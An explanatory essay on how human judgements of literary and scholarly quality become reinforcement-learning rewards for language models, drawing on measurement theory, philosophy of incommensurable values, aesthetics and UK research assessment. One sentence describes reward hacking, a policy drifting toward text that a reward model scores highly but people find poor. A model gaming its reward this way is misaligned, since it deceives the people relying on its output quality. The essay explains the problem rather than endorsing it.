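# Training AI on ratings of literary quality, scholarly insight and other goods that resist measurement

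## How does a judgement of quality become a training signal?

A language model such as ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its developers then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and write in ways that people find useful. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

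An answer key can supply the reward for an arithmetic problem, but for a short story, an essay, a research proposal or advice to someone thinking of leaving a job, developers mostly rely on human judgement, or on another model that imitates it.

Judgements of stories, proposals and advice are hard to turn into a training signal for several reasons. No outside check settles whether a story is good the way running a program settles whether it sorts a list. Judging also takes skill. A newcomer to a field may admire a clever proposal without knowing that the same experiment failed ten years ago. Even competent judges disagree, and not always because one of them has made a mistake. Finally, the quality of the whole is not the sum of merits one could list, since a story can have consistent characters, clean prose and an orderly plot and still be dull.

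*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences between stories as subjective and involving several dimensions, such as creativity and coherence. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the idea of a single "ground truth" meaningless in creative writing. The difficulty of judging stories doesn't require so strong a claim, because some stories could really be better than others even if no procedure could determine which from the text.

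### Rewards that a program can check

Judgements of quality differ from verifiable rewards, which come from an outside check such as a software test. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training on verifiable rewards in detail. For mathematics problems, the lab had its model put the final answer in a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. Over one training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

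Such a check leaves other qualities untested. R1-Zero, the model from that run, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read and had limited writing ability. For its successor, the lab added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted slightly lower performance in exchange for readable text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards wherever rules can validate an answer, and a trained scoring model for questions without a definitive answer, such as creative writing.

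Some work can be measured only in part. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks for other AI systems. Measuring how badly other models do on a benchmark is easy, but a low score can mean either that the tasks are hard or that they are broken. An agent that pursued low scores alone could write impossible tasks. The researchers therefore also had a language model judge whether each benchmark was useful and whether it measured its construct, the quality that a score is supposed to stand for.

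This matters more now than a few years ago because verifiable rewards have worked so well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits reasoning models, which developers train heavily on verifiable rewards, with a "massive step" in performance from late 2024 onwards. Writing has had no equivalent improvement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended work such as fiction, advice and brainstorming, and reports that the performance gap between such work and checkable tasks has widened.

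### From a verdict to a reward

The standard way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which begins with people reading outputs. They may give one work a number on its own, such as 4 out of 5 (a pointwise rating), or say which of two works is better (a pairwise comparison). Comparisons are more common, according to Lambert. Labellers often record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers have commonly reduced this to a bare choice before training. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract with a data vendor to collect these judgements at around half a million dollars.

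People cannot read everything the policy writes during training. R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. Rules scored those outputs, but for stories developers train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how good an output is. It can then score drafts that nobody has read.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how to turn ratings into a training signal. About 1,000 American annotators rated chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The NVIDIA team then added a layer to an existing language model to convert its internal representation of an answer into five numbers, one per quality. Training reduced the squared difference between those numbers and the human ratings. When annotators compare works instead of rating them,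 developers usually turn the pairwise comparisons into one score per work with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

The last step trains the policy to raise the predicted score. If that were the whole instruction, the policy could drift towards text that the reward model scores highly and that people find poor or unnatural, a failure that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls reward hacking. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

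maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π and π_ref differ in the probabilities they give to the same text, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. If π makes a draft ten times as probable as π_ref does, and β is 0.1, the penalty for that draft is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

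The penalty delays the point at which flaws in the reward model dominate training, but it doesn't measure quality. It restrains a fresh turn of phrase as much as a bad habit if the policy has moved equally far to produce each.

### Substitutes for the human reader

Because human judgements are expensive, developers often use an AI judge instead, a language model prompted to score or compare works. DeepSeek did this for the part of R1's training that dealt with general helpfulness. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled at random because language models tend to favour one position. The lab averaged the four verdicts and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It then used these AI judgements to train a reward model intended to capture human preferences.

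The judge often also receives a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring the work. In the basic arrangement that Motwani and colleagues describe, the judge reads the prompt, the output and the rubric and returns a number between 0 and 1. Some developers use that number as the reward, with no separate reward model.

The case for letting a model grade stories depends on the idea that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having small models write several stories for a prompt, compare them two at a time and pick a winner. The winners beat stories from a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, judged this test, so on its own the result mainly shows that two models agree. Stronger evidence comes from human readers, who preferred stories from a model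 trained on its own comparisons to stories from the same model before training 70.5% of the time.

Data on what people read can also stand in for a judgement of quality. For about 6,000 of their training pairs, Xia and colleagues took two similar stories from Douban, a Chinese literary platform, and labelled the one with more readers as better. These labels are easy to collect and reflect what real people read, but readership also depends on the title, the publication date and the author's following.

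### One story in numbers

Suppose five readers rate a short story on a scale of 1 to 5, and their scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The reader who gave it 2 found the ending sentimental, while the one who gave it 5 thought the ending was the best part.

Raters' reasons are the first thing lost, even when the raters are experts, because the form records only a number. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li and colleagues collected more than 4,000 story comparisons by professional screenwriters, but the records contain only the final choices. The team wanted a reward model that could explain its judgements, so they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write explanations. They kept about 1,400 cases in which Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first. Those explanations may be sensible, but nobody knows whether they match the screenwriters' own reasons. The finished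 reward model did predict expert choices better, matching them 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a conventional model that outputs only a score and 50% for guessing.

The mean of the five scores, 3.4, then becomes the reward model's target. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have the same mean, as do 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, so the target is the same for a story that everyone mildly liked, a story that readers either loved or hated, and the story in this example. Keeping the five scores as separate training examples would not help a model that outputs a single number and learns by squared error, because the mean is the number that minimizes the total squared error.

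The target records neither the spread of the ratings nor who gave them. It would be 3.4 whether the 5 came from a poet and the 2 from someone who dislikes fiction, or the other way round. Some projects also discard dissenting ratings. Wang and colleagues began with three annotators per answer, added two more when the first three disagreed strongly, and kept only the three ratings closest to each other. For this story, that rule would keep either 2, 3 and 3 or 3, 3 and 4, giving a target of about 2.7 or 3.3. Either way, it would discard the 5 from the reader who loved the ending.

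The team had good reasons to exclude roughly half of all annotations, since some annotators are careless and noisy ratings make for a worse reward model. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.791 in the final dataset, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise came from clearer guidelines and some from removing disagreement, and the final figure does not separate the two. The team acknowledged that annotators can differ because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding. Excluding so many annotations was probably reasonable for chatbot answers, where helpfulness tracked factual correctness very closely. It looks much harder to justify for short stories, where readers' disagreement may be the most informative part of their ratings.

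Now the policy writes four new drafts for the same prompt, and the reward model predicts scores of 3.4, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.8. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's mean score, here 3.0, from each draft's score to get the draft's advantage. Training then makes drafts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

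| Draft | Predicted score | Advantage (score minus group mean) | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | +0.4 | +1.63 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.82 |
| D | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.82 |

Motwani and colleagues use the plain difference. *DeepSeek-R1* also divides it by the group's standard deviation, as in the last column. Because of this division, the last column would be exactly the same if the four predictions had been 3.04, 3.00, 2.98 and 2.98, even though no reader would notice such small differences.

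With or without the division, the advantages do not depend on the overall level of the scores. Subtracting two points from every prediction leaves them unchanged, so the best of four bad drafts is reinforced as strongly as the best of four good ones. Developers rely on this. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which also covers training models to write short stories, includes a prompt for drafting a rubric that a weaker grader can follow. According to the prompt, the weak grader need only agree with the expert on advantage, not on absolute reward.

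Draft A's +0.4 then applies to every word of the draft, so an excellent opening and a weak last page both become more probable. Coarse feedback also makes it hard to track progress over a training run. *POLARIS* (2026), which presents a method for teaching small models to write long stories, argues against trained reward models partly because their single scores and pairwise verdicts don't make clear which qualities have improved.

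The process also loses information about what each work was compared with. A reader who has just finished several weak stories may give a 4 to one that would otherwise have earned a 3, but only the 4 is recorded. A comparison specifies the alternatives at the time of judging, but as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than those alternatives, and all the answers may be poor.

Li and colleagues' storytelling system shows the loss clearly. Their reward model compares two stories at a time, but the training method requires a separate reward for each draft. So they pick one draft from each group at random as a reference, then give +1 to every draft that the reward model rates above it and −1 to the rest. Suppose the comparisons follow the predicted scores in the table. Draft B then earns −1 if the reference is draft A and +1 if it is C or D, even though B's text is the same.

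## Can literary merit be placed on a single scale?

The calculations that turn ratings into rewards, from the mean of 3.4 to the advantages of the four drafts, all assume that readers' scores can be added, subtracted and divided. But a reader who circles 4 may have meant only that the story was better than the ones that got a 3. Whether the arithmetic makes sense depends on what the numbers stand for, which psychologists have argued about since the nineteenth century. Philosophers have asked the related question of whether merits of different kinds can be ranked at all.

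### What a number assumes

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as the loudness of a tone. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed to settle the dispute by distinguishing four kinds of scale.

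A nominal scale uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so the hardness scale for minerals would work as well with any other numbers in the same order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences. Relabelling the scale preserves this property only if it means multiplying every value by one positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

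Stevens then asked which statistics remain valid when scores are relabelled in the ways each scale allows. The median, or middle value, remains valid under any relabelling that keeps the order, but the mean does so only under the relabellings an interval scale allows. Ratings of stories seem to be ordinal, since nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5.

Suppose three readers give story A scores of 2, 2 and 5, and story B scores of 3, 3 and 2. The table shows each story's mean score under three ways of numbering the same five-point scale.

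| Labels for the five points | Mean for story A | Mean for story B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2.67 | A |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 26.7 | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 3.2, 3.4 | 2.47 | 2.67 | B |

The readers' judgments are the same in every row. Story A leads exactly when the gap between a 3 and a 5 is larger than the gap between a 2 and a 3. The usual labels make the first gap twice the second. The uneven labels would suit readers who see a large difference between a story that fails and one that works, and only small differences after that, but nobody asked these three readers which labels fit their judgments.

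The median is 2 for story A and 3 for story B under every set of labels, so it avoids the problem. But it doesn't reflect the enthusiast's high rating of story A, since the median would be the same if that 5 had been a 2.

Many comparisons are safer than this one. If one story's ratings, sorted from low to high, are each at least as high as another's, its mean is at least as high under any labels that keep the order. For example, scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a higher mean than scores of 2, 4 and 4, whatever the gaps between the labels. The labels matter when each story has the higher rating at some point in the sorted lists, which tends to happen with stories that divide their readers.

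Stevens did not want to ban means of ordinal data, which he thought often led to fruitful results and were wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using his scale types to design statistical software, which they said ignored old criticisms and several decades of work on data analysis. They have a point, since a mean rating can predict something useful even if nobody has proved that its steps are equal. But usefulness on average doesn't settle the case of stories A and B, where two equally defensible sets of labels would train a model in opposite directions.

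### Order without quantity

Psychometricians, who build tests of abilities, personality traits and attitudes, treat these attributes as quantities. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) wrote that he knew of no research programme that tested whether they are quantities, and saw little sign that anyone recognised this as an assumption. He called a science pathological when its practitioners accept its central hypothesis without testing it and don't notice that they have done so.

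Levels form an order if one of any two different levels is always greater and if, whenever a is above b and b is above c, a is also above c. The levels of a quantity must also add up. For example, a third length makes up the difference between any two unequal lengths, and we can compare that difference with others. It is often easy to say that one story is better than another, but much harder to say how much merit would close the gap, or how to recognise the same amount between two other stories. According to Michell, psychological theories can sometimes explain why one test question is harder than another, but none explains what would make a question require exactly twice the ability.

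The main reply came in answer to an earlier version of his argument. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defended item response theory, which explains test answers by a hidden trait. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference d between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = e^d / (1 + e^d)

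Researchers test such models against data and often reject them. The test covers several assumptions at once, including that there is a single trait and that the curve has the right shape, so a failure doesn't show which assumption is false. Borsboom and Mellenbergh answered that scientists never test any hypothesis in isolation.

Michell was not persuaded. He argued that a good fit proves little if test designers throw out the questions that fit badly. He also pointed out a paradox. If people always answered correctly up to the level of their ability and never above it, the data would be free of error but would yield only an order of people and questions, with no distances between them. The distances in the model come from error, and he compared them to planets that astronomers can see around a star through haze but can't find once the haze clears.

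This matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry formula has the same form, where d is the difference between two works' scores. If 73% of readers prefer one story to another, the formula puts the two about one unit apart. If all of them prefer it, the data settle the order but set no upper limit on the distance. So the distance reflects how consistently readers prefer one story, which may differ from how much better they think it is. For example, everyone might prefer a story after its author corrects a misspelt name, but think it only slightly better.

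Borsboom and Mellenbergh also conceded that much psychological research simply adds up scores and declares the total a measurement, and that this needs a justification it seldom gets. Taking the mean of five readers' ratings is an example of this practice.

Another argument gives a positive reason to think that some attributes have only an order. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, recalled that Binet, who constructed the first intelligence scale, denied that it measured intelligence. He thought it only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities. The steps of such a hierarchy may differ in kind. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, discusses a scale of independence in old age that lists abilities such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Someone who can do everything a neighbour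 can, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, and on this view neither is larger.

Stories seem to improve in different ways at different points on a rating scale. Clear sentences may raise one story's rating from 2 to 3, while an ending that changes the meaning of the first page may raise another's from 4 to 5. It isn't obvious that both improvements add more of the same quality.

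Larroulet Philippi does not think this settles the matter. A researcher can treat independence as a hidden property that the listed abilities indicate, much as physicists came to treat temperature as something behind their instruments' readings. Temperature took centuries to become a measured quantity, and early failure did not show that the attempt was hopeless. But he adds that optimists must build and test quantitative theories to justify this defence, and that no detailed theory of this kind exists for most human attributes. Literary merit is surely one of them. Checking whether a reward model predicts readers' choices is worthwhile, but it tests only the predicted order of works, not the size of the differences between them.

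### When neither work is better

Larroulet Philippi also points out that the scale of independence can't even rank two people who lose their abilities in different sequences, because neither person's remaining abilities include all of the other's. Stories usually present the same problem, since one has a memorable voice and hardly any plot, and another has the reverse.

Goods are incommensurable when they have no common unit of value. That alone need not prevent a ranking, since someone may find oatmeal clearly better than cereal without being able to say by how much. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used the word for a more serious failure, in which neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts it, is a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer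 and as a clarinettist. Derek Parfit's example concerns a literary prize, for which two poets and a novelist are competing. It gives a simple version of what Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the small-improvement argument:

1. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist.
2. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First Poet.
3. The Second Poet is not better than the Novelist.
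4. If the First Poet and the Novelist were equally good, the Second Poet would be better than the Novelist. So they are not equally good.

No set of single scores can fit all of these judgements. If the First Poet and the Novelist both get 4.0, the Second Poet, with 4.1, scores higher than the Novelist. If the First Poet and the Novelist get different scores, one is rated better than the other, which contradicts the first step, that neither is better.

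Chang challenges the idea that the judges just don't know who is better, using a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still no better than the coffee. It's hard to see what fact about their own enjoyment this person is missing. Chang also describes an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent of two candidates, Aye and Bea. After reading everything and discussing it thoroughly, the members conclude that neither has shown more talent. They have positive evidence for that conclusion, so they aren't merely unable to decide.

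A more abstract version of her argument compares two very different careers. The salary of one rises a dollar at a time, from a level where that career is clearly worse than the other to a level where it is clearly better. A single dollar surely can't turn a worse career into a better one, so at some salary in between, the career is neither worse nor better. The two careers can't be exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the first one worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

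Chang argues that the options in such cases can still be compared, though many philosophers have concluded that they cannot. Her second argument supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with the very bad Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A slight change in one respect does not seem enough to make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither of them is more creative and they are not equal, some fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

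She limits the argument to comparisons in which strengths in one respect can make up for weaknesses in another. This excludes the rule used by economists who refuse to trade one person's welfare against another's, and who call one outcome better only if someone gains and nobody loses. The argument does not work under that rule, because a tiny change can make two incomparable outcomes comparable.

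The chain also resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. That puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and perhaps "better" is vague too. John Broome defends this view in "Incommensurateness Is Vagueness", a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Some of these colours are definitely redder than the reddish orange, some definitely are not, and those in between are borderline cases. Whether a poet is better than a novelist might be borderline in the same way.

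Chang answers that people may settle the two kinds of case differently. Someone who has to call a man with thinning hair "bald" or "not bald" can toss a coin, and anyone who chooses the other label doesn't really disagree. Tossing a coin to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo would leave the question unanswered, because people could still give reasons on either side. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that if "comparable" is vague, Chang's chain is another heap puzzle, and if the word is precise, her argument assumes its conclusion or has no force against an opponent.

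The vagueness view is simpler, since everyone already accepts that words have borderline cases, and Elson's objection weakens the case for parity as a fourth relation. But the small-improvement argument counts against a single score on either view. Scoring one work 4.1 and another 4.0 ranks the first as definitely better, when the comparison is only a borderline case or the two works are on a par.

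### Who may judge, and by what rule?

Some literary comparisons are not close. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), wrote that anyone who put the minor poet John Ogilby on a level with Milton might as well claim that a molehill is as high as a mountain. Hume believed that beauty is a matter of feeling, but he still thought some verdicts were better than others. His standard is the joint verdict of judges with good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience in making comparisons, and freedom from prejudice.

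Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Literary judgements can rarely be confirmed this way. The closest test Hume offered was whether a work continues to please over time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, after fashion and rivalry had lost their influence.

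The test of time is slow, and even Hume could not predict its results. He thought Addison was obviously a greater writer than Bunyan, just as Milton was greater than Ogilby, but few critics today would agree about Addison. An annotator who rates a new story within minutes of reading it can give at best an early guess at the lasting verdict Hume had in mind.

Hume also accepted that good judges can differ without being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought it pointless to look for a standard that would decide among them. His theory therefore supports a partial ranking. It places Milton above Ogilby but does not rank Ovid against Horace, much as one would expect if great writers of different kinds were on a par.

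Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that no rule can compel anyone to find a thing beautiful. If a spectator doesn't enjoy a play, a friend may cite every critical principle in its favour, but the spectator will doubt those principles sooner than claim to have enjoyed it. Yet Kant also held that someone who calls a poem beautiful, unlike someone who merely likes a certain wine, expects everyone else to agree, even without being able to prove that the poem is beautiful.

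Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no list of features is enough to guarantee an aesthetic quality, such as a poem's power. Regular metre and rhyme can give one poem its power and make another monotonous, and a critic can truthfully cite the metre as the reason in both cases. Features can sometimes rule a quality out. For example, a picture painted entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. Sibley thought that people learn to apply words like "graceful" from examples and from critics who point things out.

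These arguments are stronger against a written list of criteria than against a reward model. A reward model also learns from examples, and Sibley does not rule out a network learning a pattern too complicated to write down. But the model learns regularities in past verdicts. If regular metre went with high ratings in the training data, the model may give a monotonous sonnet a higher score for its regular metre.

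Kendall Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) raises a different difficulty, because it suggests that a verdict on a text may depend on something outside the text. Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that jut out in different ways. Picasso's painting looks violent and dynamic to people used to flat pictures, but members of that society would see it as an unusually flat guernica and might find it cold or lifeless. Its apparent qualities depend on the category in which people see it.

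Walton also argues that some categories are more correct than others. Four things count in favour of a category: the work has many of its standard features, the work is better when seen in it, the artist intended it, and the artist's society recognised it. The last two are historical facts that nobody can learn from the work alone.

Walton wrote mainly about painting and music, but his argument readily extends to reading. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the poor of Ireland sell their children as food, is monstrous as a policy pamphlet but masterfully controlled when read as satire. Originality also depends on context, since a passage that was original in 1922 would be pastiche if written today.

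A reward model gets some context because it scores an output together with its prompt, which may ask for a satire. It usually gets much less context than a reader who knows the author, the date and related books. Walton's appeal to intention is also hard to apply to a story that a language model wrote. One might consider the intentions of the person who wrote the prompt, but that person may have intended very little.

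### Ranking for a purpose

Judges of literature rank works whether or not merit fits on a single scale, and they are mostly right to. An editor with 200 submissions and four places has to choose, as do prize juries and tutors who admit students to writing courses.

None of them needs a universal unit of merit. As Chang stresses, things are always compared in some respect. A claim that Mozart is better than Michelangelo has to specify at what, whether composing, chess or spelling. The respect can be broad, even just a list of everything that matters for the choice at hand. An editor can ask which stories would make the best spring issue, given what the magazine has already accepted, and may reasonably answer differently in the autumn.

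Selection also requires fewer judgments than a full ranking. The editor must separate four stories from the rest, but need not decide whether the best is twice as good as the fourth or put the bottom hundred in order. Most of the choices are easy because the differences in quality are large. This is true even for works of very different kinds, as when a fine poem is compared with a hopeless novel.

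Near the cut-off, the editor may face stories that are on a par and will have to pick one anyway. This is not irrational, as long as nobody takes the choice to show that the chosen story is better. The rules of the 2019 Booker Prize required a single winner, but the judges refused to pretend that one book was better and divided the prize between Margaret Atwood and Bernardine Evaristo.

### What a training score has to assume

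Some training methods, like an editor choosing between drafts, need little more than a judgment of which is better. When a system generates several drafts and keeps the best, only their ranking matters. Li and colleagues' storytelling system is similar, since its rewards depend only on whether a draft beats the reference story.

Most methods maximise an average rating, so they depend on the spacing between points as well as their order. Suppose one policy always writes stories rated 3, while another writes stories rated 2 half the time and 5 the other half. With the usual labels of 1 to 5, the second policy has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. With the uneven labels from the example above, its average drops to 2.7, below the first policy's 3. The spacing of the five points, which nobody justified, therefore determines whether training favours steady competence or risk.

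Spacing also affects the advantages of single drafts. Take four drafts rated 5, 3, 2 and 2. Their mean is 3, so the draft rated 3 has an advantage of zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. Under the uneven labels the scores become 3.4, 3, 2 and 2, the mean falls to 2.6, and the same draft now has half the advantage of the best one. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the relabellings that an interval scale allows, such as multiplying every rating by ten, but it doesn't remove the effect of unequal steps. These methods therefore require equal steps, which is the requirement with the weakest evidence.

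A single score also requires that any two works have a definite order or an exact tie. Parity, vagueness and readers' circular preferences can all prevent this. These problems are smaller in training than the examples of poets and novelists suggest, because training usually compares drafts written for the same prompt, and these are often much alike. They are greater when the prompt is open. A model asked for a story about grief might write a quiet elegy and a black comedy that are on a par.

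Suppose that the only two drafts are an elegy and a comedy, and the reward model scores them 3.5 and 3.4. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. When a jury prefers the elegy, readers can still buy the comedy, but if the reward model scores elegies slightly higher thousands of times, the policy may stop producing comedies. If it were merely vague which draft is better, developers could perhaps defend such a choice as a harmless stipulation. But if the two are on a par, people can give reasons for how to weigh tenderness against wit, and the mix of raters would settle the question without anyone having argued it.

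The remaining assumptions are that the raters are competent to judge and that the prompt and text contain enough context to predict their verdicts. Hume and Walton give reasons to doubt both for quick ratings of anonymous text. Kant and Sibley allow for a learned score, as long as nobody treats it as proof of merit. These arguments give little reason to distrust a score that separates incoherent stories from good ones. They are strongest for small differences between good works of different kinds, which the score will have to judge more and more often once the policy writes competently.

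## What did the humanities learn from research metrics?

Universities were scoring scholarly insight long before anyone trained a reward model. Since the 1980s, governments have wanted to know which departments deserve public research money, so assessors have had to compare, for example, a book on medieval poetry with an article on Weimar cinema. Humanities scholars objected to this scoring more than most, partly because the most common metrics came from the natural sciences.

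### Counting citations

The easiest score to obtain is a citation count, the number of later publications that refer to a work. A journal's impact factor for a given year is roughly the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive that year.

A two-year window for counting citations is often too short in the humanities. A historian may wait that long for the first serious reviews of a book, and the book may matter most to people writing a decade later. Many of them will cite it in books of their own, which citation databases have covered much less well than journals. The databases also cover work in English better than work in other languages, so a study of Hungarian poetry, written in Hungarian for the people best able to judge it, can look as if nobody read it.

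Scholars also cite work to disagree with it, and a footnote that rejects an argument adds as much to a citation count as one that relies on it. This is partly reasonable, since a book worth attacking has usually contributed something to its field. But citations measure attention, and a provocative mistake can easily attract more of it than a careful edition of someone's letters.

Ranking journals adds another problem, because a good journal can print a weak article. *Setting the stage for the assessment of research quality in the humanities* (Ochsner, Hug and Daniel, 2014) recalls that nearly 50 journal editors objected to the European Reference Index for the Humanities, a project to classify journals. They replied that such measures would leave them with fewer journals and much less diversity.

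Diana Hicks and four other specialists in research evaluation set out ten principles for using research metrics in the *Leiden Manifesto* (2015). The first is that metrics should support expert judgement, not replace it. They also wanted evaluators to count books by historians and work in national languages, and to protect research on local subjects. They warned against false precision as well. Publishers give impact factors to three decimal places, which avoids ties, but a difference in the third decimal doesn't justify preferring one journal to another.

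### Stars from a panel

The United Kingdom kept numerical scores for research but had experts assign them. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF) ran in 2014 and 2021, and the next is due in 2029. Panels of specialists assess work that universities submit, and the results help decide who gets about £2 billion of public money a year. REF 2029 defines research as a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared, so the panels are scoring insight.

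They judge each publication on originality, significance and rigour, and award up to four stars. The last column of the table shows how much each star rating counted in England's funding formula after the 2014 and 2021 exercises.

| Stars | Official label | Funding weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | World-leading | 4 |
| 3 | Internationally excellent | 1 |
| 2 | Internationally recognised | 0 |
| 1 | Nationally recognised | 0 |

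The written definitions are of limited help to a reader. Aberystwyth University's *REF Research Output Quality Criteria* describes four-star work as "outstandingly" novel and three-star work as "significantly" novel. Panel members have to learn the difference by scoring examples together, which is roughly how Sibley thought people learn to use words like "graceful".

Expert readers can consider things that no database contains. In an earlier REF, the arts and humanities panel said it would consider a work's "actual, likely or deserved influence". A brilliant book that nobody has cited can still deserve influence. The panel also said it would assume nothing about a work's quality from the language it was published in.

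According to REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions*, the panels' main result was a profile showing what proportion of a university's submission reached each level. Unlike an average, a profile distinguishes a department whose work is consistently three-star from one that mixes brilliant and mediocre books, but it doesn't show where the panel's readers disagreed.

The funding formula then converts stars into money. Suppose one history department submits ten works that all get three stars, and another submits five with four stars and five with two. Both average three stars, but the first earns 10 units of funding and the second earns 20. The stars only rank the work. Officials decided that four-star work was worth four times as much as three-star work, and that decision was public and open to challenge, unlike the size of the steps between a reward model's ratings.

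*The Metric Tide* (2015), a review led by James Wilsdon for the English funding council, examined whether citation counts could do the panels' job more cheaply. It compared a range of metrics with the panels' scores for almost 150,000 publications from the 2014 exercise and found that the results differed significantly. The review concluded that metrics could inform the panels but not replace them. However, the comparison shows only that metrics and panels disagree, and someone who distrusts panels could take this as evidence against the panels. Researchers have since tried to predict the panels' star ratings with AI.

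Reform has mostly moved in the direction Wilsdon's team recommended. Since 2022, hundreds of organisations have signed a European agreement to assess research mainly by qualitative peer judgement and to stop using impact factors inappropriately. In Britain, the science minister paused preparations for the next REF in September 2025. Loughborough University's *REF 2029 Update* explains that they resumed with parts of the 2021 rules intact. The REF 2029 team (2026) published the final criteria in November 2026. For the first time, the panels for medicine, physical science, social science and the humanities share their definitions of quality, though the team says the expected standard is unchanged. Salmon (2026), in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, reported that many speakers at a Universities UK conference, though not all, wanted the exercise after REF 2029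 to look quite different.

### What scholars mean by quality

Ochsner and colleagues studied what scholars of German literature, English literature and art history think good research is. Neither citations nor stars began with such a study. They started by interviewing 21 researchers in Basel and Zurich. People often recognise quality without being able to define it, so the interviewers asked for comparisons instead of definitions. Each researcher compared pairs of familiar things, such as an outstanding piece of research and a colleague they thought little of, and described how the two were alike or different.

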